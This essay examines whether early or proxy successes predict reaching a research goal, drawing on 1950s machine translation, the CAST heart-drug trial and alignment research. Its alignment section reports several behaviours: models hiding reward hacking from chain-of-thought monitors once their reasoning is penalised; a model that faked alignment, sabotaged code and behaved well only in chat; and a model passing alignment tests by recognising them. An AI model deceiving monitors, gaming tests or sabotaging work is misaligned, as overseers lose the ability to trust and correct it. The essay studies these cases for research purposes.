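KC and colleagues also found that working on easier cases was associated with less learning, as measured by how long doctors took to treat patients. This suggests that easy work can teach less than hard work, which matters because a common defence of working on neighbouring problems is that it builds skills a researcher can later use on the target problem. It may still build some of those skills.

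In the emergency department, even the measured number of patients was misleading until KC and colleagues adjusted it using a measure of how complex each case was. The alignment researcher has no such measure for adjusting her falling count of bad answers.

None of these studies had that difficulty. METR's developers picked jobs that their own projects needed, and the doctors' patients all had to be seen eventually. Researchers could check speed, confidence and choice of task within days or weeks. Finding out whether a research direction is right can take decades, so the evidence on that has to come from research programmes old enough that their outcomes are known.

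## Research programmes whose early successes did or did not reach the goal

Several of the oldest research programmes in artificial intelligence began with quick successes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of the field, thought its researchers repeatedly committed the *first-step fallacy* of inferring from an early, limited success that the whole project will succeed. He compared them to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. Dreyfus credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who made much the same argument in different words in his papers on machine translation.

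Comparing early research successes to the first steps up a hill by someone trying to reach the sky makes the fallacy look more obviously wrong than it is. Everyone knows that hills don't reach the sky, but researchers usually can't tell whether their approach can reach its goal, and sometimes early successes do lead there.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes the program, which had six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately. The stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal" depending on its ending, so one rule selected the meaning by checking the ending. Another rule swapped neighbouring words, which turned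 *gyeneral mayor* into "major general". The machine translated more than 60 sentences, mostly about organic chemistry, but the reporters preferred the others, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University professor who led the project with IBM's Cuthbert Hurd, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. He estimated that translating scientific and technical literature might require as many as 100 rules (Chemical & Engineering News, 1954). Plumb wrote in the New York Times article *Russian Is Turned into English by a Fast Electronic Translator* that there was no foreseeable limit to the number of words the machine could store.

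According to another newspaper, Dostert gave a figure of 100 rules for 20,000 words, or one rule for every 200 words. The demonstration had used one rule for about every 42 dictionary items. If the newspaper was right, Dostert expected each rule to cover nearly five times as many words in the full system as in the demonstration.

The Georgetown program was the first to translate anything by computer. But the linguist Paul Garvin had prepared its dictionary and rules with the demonstration sentences in mind. None of these sentences was a question or contained a negative, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The program chose between at most two English equivalents and used only adjacent items to do so. It would therefore have translated these sentences whether or not the approach could cope with ordinary Russian, so its success was almost no evidence that the approach could.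 Hutchins recounts that when money for a full project arrived in 1956, the Georgetown group studied the program's coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, recalls that the field made great progress at first. Researchers learned to handle idioms and reduce the size of dictionaries, and experts could usually make sense of even crude word-for-word output if they took the time. But he thought the field had since reached an impasse.

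*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) contains Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's best-known argument. In its example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Grammar doesn't determine which meaning is right, and no dictionary or program of the time contained the relative sizes of boxes and pens.

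Colleagues asked him why nobody could supply the machine with that knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know endlessly many facts by inference. For example, someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine.

Bar-Hillel also explained how partial success had misled people. Take a 20-word Russian sentence in which about a dozen words have more than one possible English rendering. Together these choices give tens of thousands of possible translations. Suppose that a program settles all but four of the words and leaves three renderings for each of those. The number of possible translations falls to

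3⁴ = 81.

If the sentence started with 40,000 possible translations, the program has eliminated 99.8% of them, and the job looks nearly finished. But a third of the ambiguous words are unresolved, and a random choice among the remaining translations would have only a 1 in 81 chance of being right. The unresolved words are also likely to be the hardest. Bar-Hillel thought that the methods of 1960 actually left at least five or six such words in an average sentence, and that the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four-fifths.

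In 1966 a committee set up by the funders of machine translation research agreed that the early results had been "deceptively encouraging". The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation* reports that the Georgetown project, after eight years of work, had to use human editors when it tried to produce useful output in 1962. The edited translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more. In tests on physics papers, people reading unedited machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension.

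The committee also observed that the 1954 samples were easier to read than the recent ones. Hutchins objects that the comparison was unfair to the later systems, which had to translate real articles instead of hand-picked sentences. He is right, but the same difference made the 1954 samples a poor guide.

According to Bar-Hillel, researchers already knew how to build a partly automated system with a human editor, but the false hope led them and their sponsors to hold out for full automation. In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1971) concluded that the attempt to match good human translators had led to a dead end. He still thought the attempt had greatly clarified the problem, and the committee credited the work with valuable knowledge about language.

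### Papert's reply

Dreyfus extended the charge to AI as a whole, where he saw early success followed by stagnation. Papert (1968), of MIT's AI laboratory, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that there was no stagnation. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While another of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a new MIT program, which beat him.

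Papert thought outsiders were mistaking maturity for stagnation. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, but by the 1960s specialists who could not have built an aeroplane themselves were solving the problems of supersonic flight. He argued that AI researchers had likewise moved on to specific technical problems, and that Dreyfus was wrong to judge each project by how much intelligence it had produced. This is a good defence of working on neighbouring problems, but it is easier to accept for aviation because aeroplanes already flew. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted only 12 seconds, but it was a real flight, whereas the Georgetown machine had translated only sentences that its makers had prepared it for.

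Papert also asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the small machines of the time had failed. He found it perverse to draw general conclusions from such tiny experiments. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to conclusions drawn from the experiments that succeeded.

On chess, Papert's side was right. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took forty years. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching far more positions than the early programs could. The early successes had been steps towards that goal, but they did very little to help a computer work out whether "pen" meant a playpen or a writing pen.

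### The route that worked

Computers eventually came to handle Bar-Hillel's sentence through machine learning, which he and Papert had both dismissed. Bar-Hillel called speculation about using learning machines for translation premature, and Papert called it romantic to expect intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Papert and Marvin Minsky proved that the simplest *neural networks*, programs that learn by adjusting large sets of internal numbers, could not compute certain functions that networks with more layers can.

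A language model is a large neural network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text. Knowing that toy boxes fit in playpens makes some sentences easier to predict, so a model can learn such facts without anyone entering them by hand. Today's models translate "The box was in the pen" correctly. Bar-Hillel's colleagues were therefore right that a machine could have the knowledge of an encyclopedia, although none of them knew how to give a machine that knowledge.

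An older idea also turned out better than Bar-Hillel expected. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy, arguing that surrounding words help only a reader who already knows about the world. Language models do use the surrounding words, often thousands of them, but they can do so because they first learned from an enormous amount of other text.

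Neural networks' test scores rose much further than most critics had expected. In 2012 Dreyfus still saw no reason to think that anyone was making progress towards AI. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked whether researchers were climbing the right hill, and argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. High test scores don't directly refute their argument, because it concerns meaning.

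A poor early result can mislead people as badly as a good one. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The 3% score did not mean that this kind of AI had reached its limit.

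The early successes of language models were better evidence than the 1954 demonstration, because developers could test the models on text that was not in the training data. A model that has only memorised its examples does badly on such a test. Good results still couldn't guarantee that the next model would improve. Developers kept changing their training methods, so the gains did not come simply from carrying on as before.

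### Was Dreyfus wrong?

Dreyfus mainly attacked attempts to build intelligence from explicit features, rules and representations. He and his brother Stuart described a rival school of AI as relying on statistics instead of logic. Language models succeeded without anyone writing explicit rules for them, and to that extent the success of neural networks supports his criticism of the rule-based approach.

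But Papert also quotes him as making a much larger claim, that digital computers could not produce intelligent behaviour and that significant progress in some areas would have to wait for an entirely different kind of machine, whose only prototype was the brain. Neural networks were partly inspired by the brain, but they run on digital computers, so this claim was wrong.

It is a fallacy to assume that a successful first step guarantees eventual success, even when the prediction comes true. Someone who saw a neural network tell a few shapes apart in 1960 and predicted the language models of 2026 would have been right, but on very little evidence. Dreyfus's mistake was to conclude that because early success doesn't guarantee eventual success, there was no reason to believe in any progress at all. Early success is usually weak evidence, but it should still change people's minds a little.

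### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

AI researchers had to wait decades to find out whether their bridging claims were true, but cardiologists tested one of theirs directly in a randomised trial.

Heart attack survivors whose hearts produce frequent extra beats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they could see the improvement on a recording of the patient's heartbeat. They prescribed the drugs widely, believing that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Maloney (1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide.

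Not every expert shared this belief. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) draws on a history of the case by the philosopher Bennett Holman. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats set off sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed to have them suppressed. But the US drug regulator agreed to approve drugs on evidence of suppression alone, after a conference at which, by Holman's account, an industry-funded chairman headed off critical discussion. Drug companies then promoted the theory to doctors, so doctors' confidence came partly from marketing and partly from watching their patients' heartbeats improve.

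The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients in 1987. A pilot study of 500 patients had been encouraging but was too small to show any effect on deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. In the full trial, doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989). They found one for 1,727 of the 2,309 patients (75%) and randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

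After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of patients on placebo (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial, and later also ended testing of the third drug, moricizine, early. In this case the share of progress that carries over from the neighbouring problem to the target, *b*, was negative.

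An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. Among 20 such patients, she would have expected 0.6 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.5 with them, and a death or two among people with damaged hearts would not have surprised her. Meanwhile, repeated recordings would have suggested to her that the treatment was working.

The trial had limits too, because a bridging claim that fails for one group of patients may still hold for another. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, call its findings indisputable for patients like those it enrolled, most of whom had had a heart attack within the previous month. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, and in muscle that is short of blood this may let a signal circle back and start a new arrhythmia. But doctors also came to avoid the drug in many kinds of heart disease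 that the trial had not studied. Karakasis and colleagues think some of those patients might benefit, though the evidence so far is mostly observational.

Other bridging claims in medicine have passed the same kind of test. Lowering high blood pressure, for instance, does prevent strokes.

### Choosing cases with hindsight

These cases are not a random sample. The heart drugs and the 1954 demonstration are famous because they misled people, and language models are famous because they succeeded so well. The cases show that researchers can have years of real successes and still end up either at their goal or nowhere near it, but they don't show how often each happens. To estimate that, someone would have to list research programmes with promising starts before knowing how they turned out, and then track their outcomes.

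The verdict on a programme also depends on when people judge it and how broadly they define it. Machine translation was a dead end in 1971 and is an everyday tool now. The attempt to write rules for Russian failed, but the broader attempt to make computers translate succeeded about sixty years late.

The mathematician James Lighthill recommended ending British funding for AI research because past optimistic predictions had all proved disappointing. Dreyfus pointed out in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the next program could still succeed despite this record. He thought a critic should also explain why projects failed where they did. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen does this better than any count of missed forecasts because it shows something translation programs lacked, and later researchers could check whether a new approach supplied it.

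## Alignment research in which the measured problem improved

Alignment researchers seldom have an outcome as clear as the deaths that cardiologists could count when they tested the heart drugs. In several recent cases, though, they measured a model or method in a second way and learned whether an improving score reflected a real improvement.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer. People read it partly to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A model asked to repair a program, for example, might rewrite the failing test instead. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning.

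*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that did not produce a released model. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent. On that figure alone, the penalty would have looked like a success, because a model that gives up shortcuts has no reason to write about them. Anyone monitoring the run by reading the reasoning would have found less and less to object to.

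But the signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. To see how far the measures diverged, suppose the model used 100 hacks during an early period of training, and that 26% more signs of hacking means 26% more hacks.

| | Early in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
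| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have quadrupled, while those it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer telltale words. Google's measures may not be directly comparable, since one is based on word counts and the others on judgments of solutions.

Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The penalty made the hacking harder to see, but it is less clear that it also caused the extra hacking, because models can get better at finding shortcuts as training goes on.

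OpenAI had already studied this kind of pressure deliberately. *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) reports that a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch hacking far more effectively than one that sees only the agent's actions and outputs. When the researchers lightly trained agents to satisfy such a monitor, the agents became more capable and better behaved. Under heavier training, they learned to hide their intentions and went on hacking. The bridging claim, that cleaner reasoning means cleaner behaviour, held only up to a point, and the monitor's verdicts alone would not have shown where that point was. Google cites its own run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

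### Well behaved in conversation

An Anthropic experiment produced a model that behaved well when answering questions, as in the alignment researcher's test set, but badly when carrying out tasks.

Hubinger and his colleagues (2025) taught a model some reward hacks and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process. It learned to use the hacks, as they expected, but it also unexpectedly cooperated with malicious actors, pretended to share its trainers' aims and attempted sabotage, including of the code for the paper itself. After standard safety training on chat-like prompts, it behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

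Anyone who had run only the chat-like tests would have concluded that the training had worked. The researchers had deliberately taught the model how to hack, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. They also found that safety training on a wider variety of prompts was effective, so the training failed more because the neighbouring problem was too narrow than because it was a neighbouring problem.

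*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The claim in the title may well be right, and less cheating is good news. But honesty on low-stakes tasks may not be much reassurance about high-stakes ones, since Hubinger's model would have passed in conversation.

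### Reading a network's features

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to find these directions. It approximates the activations **x** as

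**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ,

where each **d** is a direction, called a feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature in the current text. There may be 32 times as many features as activations, but nearly every *z* is zero at any one moment. If **x̂** is the approximation, a standard version of the training minimises the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|).

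The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, the second discourages the network from using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, recount how researchers first found features in small models that responded to DNA sequences or legal terminology, and how others scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The goal was to understand a model well enough to tell, for example, whether it was only pretending to share its trainers' aims. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so researchers compared autoencoder designs by how accurately each rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of active features. New designs kept improving on that measure.

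In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a practical test of sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. The task was to detect users' requests for harmful help, including requests disguised by a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get round a model's safeguards. The team trained detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected detectors that used only a few readable features to handle unfamiliar prompts best, because these would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

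Instead, detectors that used about 20 features did well on prompts like the ones in their training data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. A *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, was almost perfect on both. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The features did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. Fixing this made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probes also benefited from the cleaner data.

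Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied many more datasets and found that simple methods could match most of the apparent gains from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that they were "initially tricked by promising results", and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong simpler method. They looked for such methods even though they "really wanted SAEs to win", and they found the results discouraging.

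### A change of direction

Smith and colleagues' team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 it explained its wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on the method and now thought it had made significant tactical errors, because it had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity instead of by performance on practical tasks. For six months after the 2023 paper that drew the team to the subject, they felt they had learned little about whether the method could make activations readable in general.

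The team had trouble with the bridging claim. They knew the reconstruction error was falling, but not how low it had to be or what lowering it would let anyone do. An error of zero would have been wonderful, but they thought it was unrealistic.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for judging such research by tasks with checkable results that connect to a safety goal. These tasks need bridging claims of their own, which can fail. In the team's example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a test full of them but miss strategic deception. Google's accidental penalty would have defeated such a detector.

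By June 2026 the team was tracing where Gemini's safety behaviour comes from. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes much of it to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses. The team plans to try to improve the model's safety at that stage.

### What the scores measured

Korznikov and colleagues checked whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, so they knew which ones an autoencoder should find. In the more realistic version, some features appeared far more often than others. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, where 100% is perfect reconstruction and 0% is no better than always guessing the average. But three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the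 most common features, which matter most for reconstruction, and missed the rare ones, which may be what a safety researcher is looking for.

In a simpler version of the artificial test, where all features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them, so the test doesn't show that the method is hopeless.

Korznikov and colleagues took autoencoders for real language models, fixed part of each at or near random values, trained the rest, and compared the result with a fully trained autoencoder.

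| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people or programs can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The alignment researcher had to guess how well an approach would score if it were largely irrelevant to the problem, but this comparison measured it. Partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, so a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The similar scores are not evidence that the features are meaningless, since the partly random versions still learned a good deal.

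Some of the progress may not have been progress on the neighbouring problem either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the standard set of tests for autoencoders. He trained four variants of one design three times each, from different random starting points. On several measures, each of the three rounds produced a different winner, so a researcher who ran the comparison once would have learned almost nothing from seeing her variant come first on those measures. At some settings, two of the measures gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained. The most reliable test used 113 datasets, up from five in an older version.

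*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) concludes that good performance on functional tests does not guarantee reproducible features. Similarly, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports that autoencoders for a fine-tuned language model had much lower reconstruction error than autoencoders for the original model, but were far worse at detecting AI-written text. The language models also differed, so reconstruction is not the only possible explanation for the gap in detection.

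### Searching for what nobody has named

People who still use sparse autoencoders object that DeepMind tested them on the wrong task. Marks, an interpretability researcher, responded to the March 2025 results by saying that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they rely on a few concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right concepts.

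Nanda answered that the detector experiment was only one of his reasons. Other practical tests had failed, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He would have accepted autoencoders doing slightly worse than the best method, but he thought the size of the gap meant that they had missed the relevant concepts. Marks agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's thinking had good reason to be disappointed. He had never relied on that hope himself, and expected that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, even a rough version would be.

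In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the results by arguing that autoencoders may be a poor tool for acting on concepts people can already name but a powerful one for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to detect, so it can't discover unknown concepts on its own. The DeepMind team largely agrees, and mentions that autoencoders have helped researchers uncover a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. But Marks reports that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning also did well in the same exercise, so the autoencoders may not explain the success.

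Work on discovery and auditing continues. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), for example, uses sparse features as shared variables for examining several language models.

Some critics think *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went too far. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers judge interpretability against methods that ignore a model's internals, work that scores well survives whether or not it produced any understanding. If that is right, the team has replaced one neighbouring problem with another. Researchers working on the new one can at least get unpleasant surprises like the one in March 2025, which they did not get from falling reconstruction error.

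### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Companies often report safety benchmark scores when they release a model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked how much of the improvement in these scores was specific to safety. They gave dozens of chat models a general capability score based on standard ability tests, then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that score and with the amount of computing used in training. Many correlated strongly with both.

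An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that across existing models a safety score *s* tends to follow a capability score *c* according to

*s* = 40 + 5*c*.

A company's new model raises *c* from 6 to 9, and its safety score rises from 70 to 86. The formula predicts 85 for any model that capable. Greater capability would therefore usually bring 15 of the 16 points, so at most one point is due to the company's safety research. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting the whole gain as safety progress.

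The gain may still be worth having, since users benefit if a model gives fewer false answers because it knows more. But if the goal is for safety to keep ahead of capability, a score that mostly measures capability doesn't show whether that is happening. The correlation also has other possible causes. For example, the companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, which would make the two scores rise together even if neither affected the other. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

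Researchers have since found that a model can score better on alignment tests because it recognises them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. A researcher who had only the test score would have seen a perfect result.

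Later evaluations try to account for this. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* measures both how often a model makes the wrong choice and how often it seems to know that it is being tested.

### Successes that carried over

Anthropic used a technique from interpretability to find out why the rate was 0%. Researchers can compare a model's activations on two prompts, one with a concept and one without it, and take the difference as a direction for that concept. They can then strengthen or weaken the concept by adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs, which they call *steering*. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in about 8% of cases.

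This is a success for tractable work. Steering relies on the idea that models represent concepts as directions, which researchers had studied in simpler settings. It worked on an abstract concept in a leading model when a real safety audit depended on it. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts and did at least as well as any from sparse autoencoders, even though researchers had put a lot of effort into those.

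The 8% could be too high or too low. Subtracting the direction might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, if the direction also contained something related to misalignment. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but says researchers should check for it. Steering also only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, so the true figure could be higher. A method that works on Sonnet 4.5 may not work on a more capable model, although the DeepMind team considers success with Sonnet 4.5 one of the best available ways to predict which methods will.

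The linear probes in the harmful-prompt experiment generalized even more clearly. Smith and colleagues trained them on 4,046 examples, using weaker jailbreaks where possible, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with jailbreaks absent from the training data. The test also included harmless tasks built on alarming text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. A detector that had only learned to react to violent words would have wrongly flagged these tasks as harmful.

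The team scored the detectors by the probability that they would rate a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. The probes scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the harder, unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes did, and expect that probes could monitor leading models today with little compute.

Monitoring real users would be even harder, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe this good catches 98% of the harmful prompts but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among a million prompts, it would catch 98 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged prompt in 100 would be harmful. The probe could still be very useful as a first filter, since a slower and more expensive check would have to examine only about 1% of the traffic.

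## The dispute among alignment researchers over tractable work

Alignment researchers who agree that linear probes work well can still disagree about whether such results help align *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people). Some think that most of their colleagues have drifted into working on a related problem instead. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares the field to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

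Wentworth's essay explains how a field could end up streetlighting. He doesn't try to prove that most alignment research is like this and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, so the essay contains little evidence for the claim.

### Who stays in the field

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when something has fooled the sensors people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small, tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. The funders can easily see that Bob has results but can hardly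 measure whether they matter.

Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty people work on hard problems and fifty on easy ones. In each funding round, a person on a hard problem has a 5% chance of producing something visible, and a person on an easy one has an 80% chance. Only people with something to show stay. On average, 2.5 people remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones, so the share working on easy problems is

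40 / (40 + 2.5) ≈ 94%.

If another hundred people join before each later round, split the same way, the share of the field working on easy problems settles at about 99%. Even if funders gave the original hundred people three rounds to produce something, about seven would remain on hard problems and nearly fifty on easy ones, so easy problems would still have 87% of the field.

This calculation doesn't include the value of the work, so the share would be 94% whether the easy problems were worthless or exactly what the world needed. Wentworth accepts this, and says that under his model the easy problems may be the right ones. The result also doesn't depend on researchers fooling themselves, so Bob may be quite right about how well his work on debate is going.

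So the popularity of tractable work is poor evidence for or against its usefulness. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), Steven Byrnes describes a similar split between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to be catastrophically misaligned unless someone makes a technical breakthrough, and almost everyone who works on or studies language models. The difference in numbers is weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because people who think language model research misses the point mostly don't go into it. The few who stay in theoretical work likewise stay because they believe in theory.

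*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a March 2026 essay by the writer plex, gives more reasons why the easier problem attracts people. AI companies know how to hire for it, experiments produce results quickly, the work improves products, and funders can tell whether a project has succeeded. These reasons are plausible, but they would also apply to a field that had chosen its problems well.

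Alice's decision is less obviously correct than Wentworth makes it sound. Suppose that a promising approach to her problem would produce something visible within a few months 5% of the time, and a hopeless one never would. Her failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which would lower her estimate that the approach is promising from 50% to about 49%. She may have better evidence, because she also learned why the problem is hard. But a commenter on Wentworth's essay doubted that the known objections rule out either Alice's line of work or Bob's, and complained that people too often stop at the first apparent hurdle.

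### Flinching away

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he sees newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone has had time to select them. His example is Carol, who also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide its faults and spoil the feedback for training. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. Within a few seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start, so she flinches and goes back to something easier.

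In this account, Carol finds reasons for her work after choosing it. She may make a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. Wentworth thinks the same thing happened in Arnold's puzzle-game sessions. She may also say that working on an easier version will bring useful partial progress, or that her work is for near-term AI, which can then help with the harder problem. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether her work is useful, because the people around her treat it as useful.

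This probably describes some people. Benson-Tilsen, another critic of the field, wrote in the discussion that researchers used to admit openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends. But nobody can use the model to tell who is flinching. Partial progress and help from near-term AI are both bridging claims, and a researcher who had thought hard about her choice might give either as her reason. Wentworth also says that a flincher who loses one argument will promptly find another, so he doesn't think the details of the arguments matter much. But then anything Carol says fits the model, even if her reasons are good.

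One reviewer of the essay called this "armchair psychologizing". A commenter reversed the method in a parody about a physicist called John, who has to keep telling himself that only physicists do real work. The parody makes a fair point that anyone can invent an unflattering motive for anyone else, though neither response shows that Wentworth is wrong about Carol. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about what other people think, and apologises for being unfair to them.

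As a remedy, Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, because in his experience physicists who grasp the hard problems immediately see footholds. But seeing a foothold is a feeling of progress, which Wentworth doesn't accept as evidence in Bob's case. The physicists may well be right, but to show it they would need results that bear on the target problem, as Wentworth asks of everyone else.

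### Plans that miss the hard part

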